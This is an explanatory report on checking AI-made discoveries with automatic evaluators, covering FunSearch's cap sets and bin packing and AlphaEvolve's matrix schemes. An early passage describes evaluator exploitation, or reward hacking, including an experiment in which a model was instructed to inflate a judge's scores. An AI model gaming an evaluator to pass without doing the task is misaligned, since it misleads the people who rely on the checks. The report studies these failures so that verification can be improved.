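# Checking AI discoveries after they are made: automatic evaluators, correctness and safe use

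## What it means to check an AI's output after it is made

Checking an AI system's output after it is made means running a fixed procedure on a finished product, such as a program, a mathematical proof or a circuit design, to find out whether it meets a stated standard. The procedure needs no knowledge of how the product was made, which makes it useful for AI systems that produce results their makers did not foresee. Most of these systems rely on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text or code on request. Two well-known examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind uses to search for new programs and mathematical constructions. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count both among the clearest successes of recent years. They hold that such discoveries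 deserve trust precisely when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, decides what counts.

In this report, an artifact is what the AI system outputs. The generator is the part of the system that proposes artifacts, and the evaluator is the fixed procedure, usually a program that people wrote, that gives each one a score or a verdict. A specification states precisely what an artifact must do, and an artifact can be correct only relative to a specification. Safety in use is separate from correctness and depends on whether using the artifact causes unacceptable harm, given who uses it and in what setting.

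### Why checking can cost less than finding

The number 8051 is the product of two primes. One way to find them by hand is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. Every division leaves a remainder until the twenty-third prime, 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to confirm that their product is 8051. A cleverer searcher would notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and skip the divisions, but the same multiplication would confirm the answer. If the claim is also that both factors are prime, the checker can divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is enough because any composite number below 100 has a prime factor below 10.

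The gap between checking a factorization and finding one becomes enormous with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. A computer can confirm a proposed factorization of the product in a split second, but finding the factors from the product alone is practically impossible. The security of the internet depends on this difference.

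In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a short certificate, extra information that lets a fast procedure confirm the answer. For an instance x of length n and a certificate w, "short" and "fast" mean that the length of w and the running time of the procedure V(x, w) grow no faster than some fixed power of n. V accepts at least one w when the answer is yes, and none when it is no. For the question "does 8051 have a divisor between 2 and 89?", the number 83 is a certificate. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a procedure can solve within the same kind of time limit without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

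The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". A round trip through fifty cities that comes to 4,900 kilometres proves that a trip under 5,000 exists, because anyone can add up the distances. Nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for the claim that no shorter trip exists. An AI system that produces a record-breaking object can therefore establish that the record is at least that good without settling whether it is the best possible. Only some problems are in NP, and much of what people want from AI systems, such as a sound business plan, comes with no certificate at all.

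### Generator, evaluator and selection

Systems that use the asymmetry run a loop. People first write a specification and an evaluator for it. The generator then proposes a batch of artifacts, the evaluator scores each one, and a selection rule keeps those with high scores. In many systems, these go back to the generator as examples to improve on in the next round. The loop still works if the generator is wrong nearly all the time, as long as the evaluator is right.

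When correct proposals are rare, even an evaluator that makes few errors can accept more wrong artifacts than correct ones. Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's proposals are correct, and that the evaluator accepts all of these along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong artifacts among those accepted is then f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)). If one proposal in a thousand is correct and the evaluator accepts one in a hundred of the wrong ones, about 91 percent of the accepted artifacts are wrong. Harder problems have a smaller p, which increases this share unless f is zero. An evaluator with f = 0 is called sound, meaning that it never accepts an artifact that fails the specification.

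The calculation assumes that errors are random, but in a loop they are not, because selection favours whatever scores well, including artifacts that exploit a fault in the evaluator without doing the task. Researchers call this evaluator exploitation or reward hacking, and it does not require any intent to deceive. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes experiments in which AI judges picked the best of many candidate programs for standard coding exercises, and the experimenters then ran the programs to see which ones worked. A weak judge lost its soundness under this kind of selection, and a stronger judge held up significantly better. A language model instructed to inflate the judge's scores failed to do so, but selecting from the same banks of programs not written to fool the judge still produced false passes.

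### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in how much a pass establishes. The strongest is the exact check, which covers every case in the claim without sampling or rounding error. Multiplying 83 by 97 is an exact check. So is a program that takes a list of points with whole-number coordinates and confirms, pair by pair, that no two are closer together than the claim allows. Rounding is easy to overlook. Computers usually store fractions to about sixteen significant digits, and a checker that uses such approximations may accept two shapes that overlap very slightly. Even when the arithmetic is exact, a reader still has to trust a short program, the machine it runs on and the wording of the claim.

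Some claims cover infinitely many cases, which no machine can check one at a time, but a formal proof can cover them all at once. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step, so trust in the result depends on the kernel. A formal proof is logically no weaker than an exact check, but it comes second here because the statement it proves is usually much longer than "83 × 97 = 8051", and people are more likely to have written the wrong statement.

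Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program meant to sort a list, whose specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because it omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Their test collection includes 182 cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the formal specification deliberately differs from the English request. All 182 pass verification. To catch such mismatches, the researchers have one language model translate the specification back into English without access to the request, and a second model compare the two texts. The average of the share of faithful specifications the tool accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it disputes is 88 to 93 percent across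 four formal languages, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model given both the request and the specification at once. A correct proof may therefore still depend on a translation step that is wrong about one time in ten.

Tests on sampled inputs are weaker than proof but far more common. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988) notes that exhaustive testing is impractical for most programs, and that the tester needs an independent way of knowing the right output for each input tested. A program that fails on one input in a thousand will pass a thousand randomly chosen tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the generator's search has used the same tests for many rounds, a pass is even weaker evidence, because the artifact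 may fit those tests and little else. The usual remedy is a held-out test on data the search did not use.

A simulator is a program that imitates a system, such as a road or a chip, so that an artifact can run against the imitation. Its results depend on its assumptions, and where those fail to hold, a good score carries no information about the real system. A predictive model is further removed from the real system. It is itself a product of machine learning, and it estimates a property, such as the stability of a crystal, from patterns in past data. Such estimates tend to be worst for cases unlike the data, and a search for novelty leads directly to those cases. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, tabulates what each kind of evidence permits a researcher to claim. A researcher may claim that a specified predictive model supports a candidate, but not that the candidate's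 mechanism or function has been proved experimentally.

The last kind of check is a judge, human or AI, who reads the artifact and gives an opinion. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose makers found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded the results. Sources disagree about where human judgment belongs in the order. Ding and colleagues set out eight tiers, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments next, and human judgment in the bottom band, a little above the model's opinion of its own work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar ranking but calls human expert review the "gold standard", to be used for high-stakes decisions. Part of the disagreement is about what the judge has to decide. A compiler finds type errors more reliably than an expert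 does, but it can't tell whether the specification was the right one to write, which an expert sometimes can.

### Which tasks are easy to verify

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In the bolder half of this "law", every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". Wei names five conditions:

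1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. The score ranks solutions by degree, instead of only passing or failing them.

The task of fitting eleven hexagons of side one into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all five criteria, and AlphaEvolve has worked on problems of this sort. A Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet is much harder to check than to propose, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand. Someone who has written an answer key for a mathematics contest, or a thorough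 set of test cases for a programming problem, can then check any number of attempts with little effort.

As evidence, Wei says that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are easy to verify, and that AI has solved those proposed so far. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The history of benchmarks is therefore a biased sample, with few tasks that are hard to verify. The fourth condition is also weaker than soundness, because a verdict can track quality very well over ordinary solutions and still be wrong about exactly the odd ones that a search finds.

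Some ideas have no fixed evaluator when one is needed. The mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. Tao's example of how slow evaluation can be is Copernicus, whose model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate. An evaluator that scored only accuracy would have rejected it.

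John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, disputes the common claim that verification is easier than generation. People who make this claim often have the complexity classes P and NP in mind. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth replies that NP consists of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the claim amounts to saying that verification is easier wherever verification is easy. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. A commenter on the post adds that anybody can multiply two primes, but recognising that a given number is such a product would require factoring it.

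It is hard to tell whether 8051 is prime by looking at it, but easy once someone supplies the factors 83 and 97. Similarly, another commenter notes that no general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check whether a given text proves that it does. Much of Wentworth's objection can therefore be met by requiring a certificate, such as the factors or the proof, and sending back any output that lacks one. The objection still applies to claims that something is absent. An engineer can usually confirm a security hole quickly once someone points to it, but showing that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack, which is harder still when whoever wrote the program had reason to hide a hole.

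In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of their disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comes from a belief that verification is generally easy. That belief would imply that people can safely delegate almost any kind of work. The examples on both sides support a narrower conclusion, that delegation is safe when the worker can be made to supply a certificate and a certificate can cover the claim.

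### Correct against a specification, safe in use

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In 1984, Barry Boehm phrased the two as the questions "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), verification shows that the software corresponds to what was specified, and validation shows that the system meets its operational goals. Even a proof provides only verification. Collofello reports the view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only a proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another.

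Validation comes closer to establishing safety but does not establish it, because a product can be exactly what its buyers wanted and still injure other people. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. A chemical plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while it pollutes the land around it. A gun fired in an empty desert is reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable and not safe. For Leveson, safety belongs to a whole system, including its people and surroundings, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. Of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has studied, none came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe.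 Most of these accidents happened in industries that test their code rigorously, so the finding may not apply to ordinary software. It does suggest that once code has passed its checks, the remaining danger lies mainly in the requirements.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 shows how this happens. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This was a requirement carried over from Ariane 4, where it had made it easier to restart an interrupted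 countdown. The routine computed a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The software then followed its specification, which required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any such error. That rule is sensible for a random hardware fault, when a backup can take over, but here the backup ran identical software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The resulting aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

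Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The system-wide simulations used software stand-ins instead of the real units. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists simulation of real trajectories on the unit's electronics among the corrective measures.

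Leveson concludes that the software was safe in Ariane 4 and that only the system around it had changed. The Inquiry Board is a little more critical of the code and blames "specification and design errors", since a protected conversion would have avoided the shutdown. A formal proof might not have helped. Proving that the number always fits into 16 bits requires assuming a limit on horizontal velocity, and the proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit.

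Ariane's engineers knew which rocket they were building and could have included its trajectory in the tests. But when nobody can predict an AI system's outputs, people have to write the evaluator before they know what artifacts it will check, and often before anyone knows where those artifacts will be used. An artifact that passes meets the specification, but somebody still has to find out whether the specification fits the place of use.

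## FunSearch: cap sets and bin packing

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on two main problems, which require different kinds of evidence. In the cap set problem, a question in pure mathematics, a short exact check settles whether a result is correct. In bin packing, the task of fitting items into as few containers as possible, the researchers could measure quality only on sample inputs. Google DeepMind followed FunSearch in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which, according to the survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), can write code in any programming language, whereas FunSearch focused on Python.

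### How the search works

Someone who uses FunSearch writes most of the program by hand. This fixed part, the skeleton, contains routine code and whatever structure the user already knows, and it leaves one function open. For cap sets the open function takes a point and returns a number, its priority. The skeleton adds points in order of priority and skips any that would break the rules. The user also supplies an evaluator and a trivial first version of the function, which returns zero for every point. The system then repeats these steps:

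1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, and adds the heading of an empty version 2.
2. A language model writes the body of version 2. The researchers used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without any extra training on their problems.
3. The evaluator runs the completed program in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it off the internet. In the cap set runs the program had 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
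4. The evaluator discards programs that crash, run out of time or produce invalid output, and scores the others. The score of a cap set is the number of points in it.
5. The scored program enters the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

The database has ten separate populations, called islands. A new program joins the island its two parents came from, so a weak approach cannot take over the whole search. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

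The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that repeating one experiment of two million samples with StarCoder, an openly available model, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. Nobody can read that many programs before they run, so the sandbox is important for protecting the computers that do the searching. It does not test whether the winning program is any good.

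### Checking the 512 points

A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three of the points on a line. The arithmetic is modulo 3, so only the remainder after division by 3 counts, and lines can wrap around. Three different points x, y and z lie on a line exactly when x + y + z = 0 modulo 3 in every coordinate, or equivalently, when the three values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line, although they would not on ordinary graph paper.

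Any two points therefore determine the third point on their line. Where the two agree in a coordinate, the third has the same value, and where they differ, it has the remaining value. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4 in two dimensions, as their six pairs show:

| Pair | Point that would complete the line |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) |
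| (0,0) and (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (1,2) |

None of the points in the right-hand column belongs to the set. Four is also the largest possible size in two dimensions. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112.

In dimension 8 there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 of them. FunSearch found one with 512. To check it, a program first confirms that the list holds 512 different points, each with eight coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2. For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points, it then computes the one point that would complete the line and looks it up in the list. If none of these completing points is in the list, the set is a cap set. For example, the set contains (1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1) and (2,2,2,2,2,2,2,2), whose line passes through the point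 with eight zeros. That point is absent, since every point in the set has four, five or eight nonzero coordinates.

Checking every pair covers all 22,238,720 triples, because a line inside the set would turn up three times, once for each pair of its points. The check takes about a million one-digit calculations, which an ordinary computer finishes almost at once. Anyone who doubts the checker can write another in a few lines of code.

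FunSearch's own evaluator only counts the points. The skeleton ensures that they form a cap set. Each time it adds a point, it computes the third point on the line through the new point and each earlier one, and excludes all of these third points from the set. By the 512th point, it has done the same 130,816 calculations as the separate pair check. The language model writes only the priority function, so a bad suggestion produces a small cap set, never an invalid one. The pair check is still useful because it doesn't depend on the skeleton being free of errors.

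*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) expresses the result logically as the statement that a cap set with more than 496 points exists among these 6,561 points. The 512-point cap set proves this statement but doesn't settle whether a 513-point one exists. Holden (2026) reports in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* that 512 is still the largest known size in dimension 8.

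### The growth bound and the case for readable programs

Mathematicians care more about how the largest size grows as the number of dimensions increases. If cₙ is the largest size in n dimensions, the growth rate is the value that the nth root of cₙ approaches. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on it. Joining every point of one cap set to every point of another yields a cap set in the combined dimensions, so the 512 points give 512² points in dimension 16 and 512³ in dimension 24. This gives a bound of the eighth root of 512, about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of about 2.196 from the old 112-point set in dimension 6. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that no fixed cap set gives the best possible bound in this way.

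The researchers therefore ran a second search, for objects called admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones more efficiently. An admissible set is a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. In the kind they used, every vector has the same number of nonzero entries, but in different positions. Any three vectors must also have a coordinate where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or two zeros and one nonzero number. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, Tyrrell (2022) had used such sets to raise the bound to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. FunSearch's first admissible set, with vectors of length 12, raised it to 2.2184.

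The researchers read the code and noticed that the best priority function handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They had not instructed the system to look for this symmetry. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only sets with this symmetry, a much smaller space, and found a set of 237,984 vectors of length 24, which gives a bound of 2.2202.

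Checking a set of that size is harder than checking the 512 points, because the condition concerns triples and there are about 2.2 quadrillion of them. Symmetry helps here too, because the researchers proved that they need to test only a far shorter list of representatives, from which the rotations produce all the others. The growth bound, unlike the 512-point result, is a claim about infinitely many dimensions, so deriving it from the finite check also requires earlier theorems.

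This episode is the best evidence for searching among programs instead of directly for the object. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the objects worth finding usually have structure, and that a program can express that structure briefly. A function of a few lines generates the 237,984 vectors. Experts can also read short code for ideas. In the function for the 512-point set, the researchers noticed repeated comparisons of coordinates at mirrored positions, which led them to an explicit rule. The set has 128 points with no zeros, 256 with four nonzero coordinates and 128 with five, and the rule determines which points of each type belong. Holden tested the rule on all 6,561 points and showed that the FunSearch set is equivalent to one that can be derived by hand from a 236-point cap set published in 1994. The same construction, which Holden developed with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6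 Astra, raises the record in dimension 9 from 1,082 to 1,104.

Others have since improved the growth bound as well. *X-evolve* (2025), another search driven by a language model, reached 2.2203, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, reached 2.2292 with a different construction. The best upper bound is about 2.755. FunSearch's contribution was real but very small compared with what remains unknown. Over a hundred dimensions, the change from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the number of points by about 1.1, while the gap between 2.2202 and the upper bound is a factor of more than two billion.

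### How often the search succeeded

Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512. The check is exact, so the 136 failed runs used computing time but do not make the four successes less certain. Admissible sets were easier, and all 15 reported runs beat Tyrrell's bound.

The researchers ran ablations, removing one part of FunSearch at a time to see which parts mattered. Each run searched for a complete admissible set of 3,003 vectors of length 15. The full system found the set in 2 of 5 runs. With one earlier program in each prompt instead of two, it succeeded in 1 of 5. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or when every prompt contained only the initial program. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, but average scores fell most, and by a large amount, when the system had no skeleton or did not feed good programs back into the prompts.

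The choice of model mattered less. StarCoder never completed the set, but its partial sets were large enough to beat the earlier growth bound. When the researchers replaced the language model with random edits to the code, no run came within 240 vectors of the target, even after more than 50 million programs. The random edits still did better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection account for a good part of the method's performance.

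### Bin packing: a valid answer of uncertain quality

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which picks the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which picks the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority.

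The skeleton places an item only in a bin that has room for it, so every packing is valid, whatever the function returns. Anyone can confirm this by adding up the item sizes in each bin. Calling the function a good heuristic (a rule of thumb that usually works well) is a claim about how it will perform on sequences of items that have not arrived yet.

For the first heuristic, the researchers generated 20 training sequences of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. They used 20 more sequences of 250 items to choose the best candidate, then tested it on the OR-Library, a public benchmark. They trained a second heuristic on 5 sequences of 5,000 items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which can resemble the item sizes in many real scheduling problems. The figures below give the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound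 on the fewest possible.

| Test set | Items per sequence | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The heuristics' advantage over best fit grows on sequences much longer than those used in training, so they were not merely overfitted to the training sequences. The tests properly use held-out sequences, but in every row the item sizes come from the same distribution as in training, and the last row uses only one sequence.

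Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran the heuristics on 6,064 sequences from 12 collections with varied item sizes and bin capacities. Best fit came first among ten heuristics. FunSearch's OR-Library heuristic came second, and its Weibull heuristic came last, with an average excess of 113.21 percent against 5.85 percent for best fit. A company that adopted the Weibull heuristic for a different kind of load could therefore use more than twice the bins it needed, even though every packing would be valid.

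Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the heuristics do well in some cases. Suppose a bin has 60 units of space left and an item of size 42 arrives. Best fit may put it there and leave a gap of 18, which no later item can fill because the smallest item has size 20. The OR-Library heuristic accepts a bin if at most 7 units would remain, and otherwise looks for one where more than 21 would remain. Keeping such bins open helps only if many more items are coming. With fewer than about 90 items, best fit does better on average.

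They then turned this idea into a rule with two adjustable thresholds. After tuning for each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop, their rule did slightly better than FunSearch's heuristics, even on the distributions for which FunSearch had evolved them. They concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them. They also dispute that the heuristics are easy to interpret. The Weibull heuristic is only four lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, and they had to run experiments to find out what the function does. In practice it usually opens a new bin if the item would leave less than about 20 units of space in the emptiest open bin, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. Short code helped with the cap sets, but people can't always understand a short program by reading it.

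Romera-Paredes and colleagues called the distributions well studied, but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing with these particular distributions. Beating best fit on them is a weaker achievement than beating a record that mathematicians had tried to improve for years, and Herrmann and Pallez are right that it is not a mathematical discovery.

### Ernest Davis's criticism

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted the results but objected to how their makers and the press presented them. One example in Davis (2024), *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, is a Technology Review report that a language model had been used to "crack a famous unsolved problem". Davis is right to object to this, because the cap set problem asks for the largest possible size of a cap set, and that question remains open.

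A second objection, from Davis, is that the language model is never told what problem it is working on. It sees two functions and produces a third, a million times over, and a superhuman mathematician in the same position would have no chance to use its abilities. This is slightly overstated, because the description attached to the priority function in the published skeleton mentions adding a point to "the cap set", and the prompt keeps the form of the skeleton, so it probably included those words. But the prompt did not include the greedy algorithm or the evaluator, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model uses little context about the problem. The model mostly contributes by proposing plausible changes to code, which helps the search considerably. Davis reports, from figures the team supplied, that the best run on the 3,003-vector problem began 1,161 vectors short of the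 target and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, while random edits needed more than a million programs to come within 800.

Davis also expected the method to remain niche. It needs a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a skeleton with one part left open, conditions that Romera-Paredes and colleagues also list. But Davis also said there was "essentially zero reason" to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with pressing practical problems. That forecast now looks wrong, since AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of loop and has produced a heuristic for Google's data-centre scheduling, a form of bin packing.

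Finally, Davis asks which other problems the team tried and whether it reported only the successes. The answer would matter to anyone deciding whether to use such a system on a new problem, because four published successes give little information about how often the system fails. It would not affect the result for the 512 points, which pass the pair check regardless of how many other searches failed.

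## AlphaEvolve in mathematics: exact constructions and leaky evaluators

FunSearch could change one short function inside a human-written program, and its published results took about a million samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, rewrites whole programs and needs only thousands of samples. In mathematics it has found objects as easy to check as the 512-point cap set. It has also produced worthless objects with excellent scores, usually because the evaluator only approximated the condition mathematicians cared about.

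### From one function to a whole program

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with the same parts as FunSearch's. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, supplies a simple first version and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Language models, at first Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, propose edits, each giving a passage to remove and its replacement. The edits can affect several functions at once in a file of hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines.

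FunSearch also needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. It can run each candidate on small tests first and go on to harder ones only if the results are promising. It can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues find that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score, because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. Users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity, in which case part of the score is that model's judgment.

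The most important change for mathematics is that AlphaEvolve's programs usually search for an object, whereas FunSearch's built it directly. Each program starts with the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to search. It is scored on the best object it finds. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) points out that one slow call to a language model can then start a search that takes little compute to go through millions of candidates. Search programs are harder to learn from, but the final object is as easy to check as before.

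### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the product C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Each row of the table below shows a combination of entries of A, the combination of entries of B it is multiplied by, and the entries of C that the result is added to or subtracted from.

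| Product | From A | From B | Goes into C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | + c₁₁, + c₂₂ |
| 2 | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | + c₂₁, − c₂₂ |
| 3 | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | + c₁₂, + c₂₂ |
| 4 | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | + c₁₁, + c₂₁ |
| 5 | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | − c₁₁, + c₁₂ |
| 6 | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | + c₂₂ |
| 7 | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | + c₁₁ |

The entry c₁₂ is the sum of products 3 and 5, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

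A program can check the whole scheme without doing any algebra. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to pick one entry each from A, B and C. The product of the first two entries should appear once in the third for eight of these choices and not at all for the other 56. Arranged in a cube, these 64 counts of one or zero form the matrix multiplication tensor. Each row of the table also gives a cube of 64 numbers, called a rank-one tensor, in which every number is the product of three coefficients, one from each column. The scheme is correct exactly when the seven cubes add up to the matrix multiplication tensor in all 64 places.

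For a₁₁, b₂₂ and c₁₂, the target is 0. Row 3 contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, row 5 contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the other rows contribute nothing, so the sum matches the target. For a₁₁, b₁₂ and c₁₂, the target is 1, and only row 3 contributes, giving 1.

A scheme with R multiplications is a sum of R rank-one tensors. For 4 × 4 matrices the tensor has 16³ = 4,096 entries, 64 of which are 1. Applying Strassen's method to a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, and again to each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Checking it means computing 4,096 × 48 = 196,608 products of three coefficients, adding them up in groups of 48 and comparing each sum with the corresponding tensor entry. If all 4,096 sums match, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4 × 4 complex matrices, because the coefficients don't depend on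 the numbers in the matrices.

The evolved programs adjust decimal numbers in small steps and end up near a solution, but the check has to be exact. An evaluator that accepted small errors would be unsound, since for some tensors a sum with too few terms can come arbitrarily close to the tensor without ever equalling it. Novikov and colleagues therefore round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking. Computers store such numbers exactly, and the product of three of them is a multiple of one eighth, so the sums contain no rounding error either. The prompt mentioned the preference for near-integer solutions. The program that found the 48-term scheme, the result of 15 successive changes, included a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards integers and half-integers.

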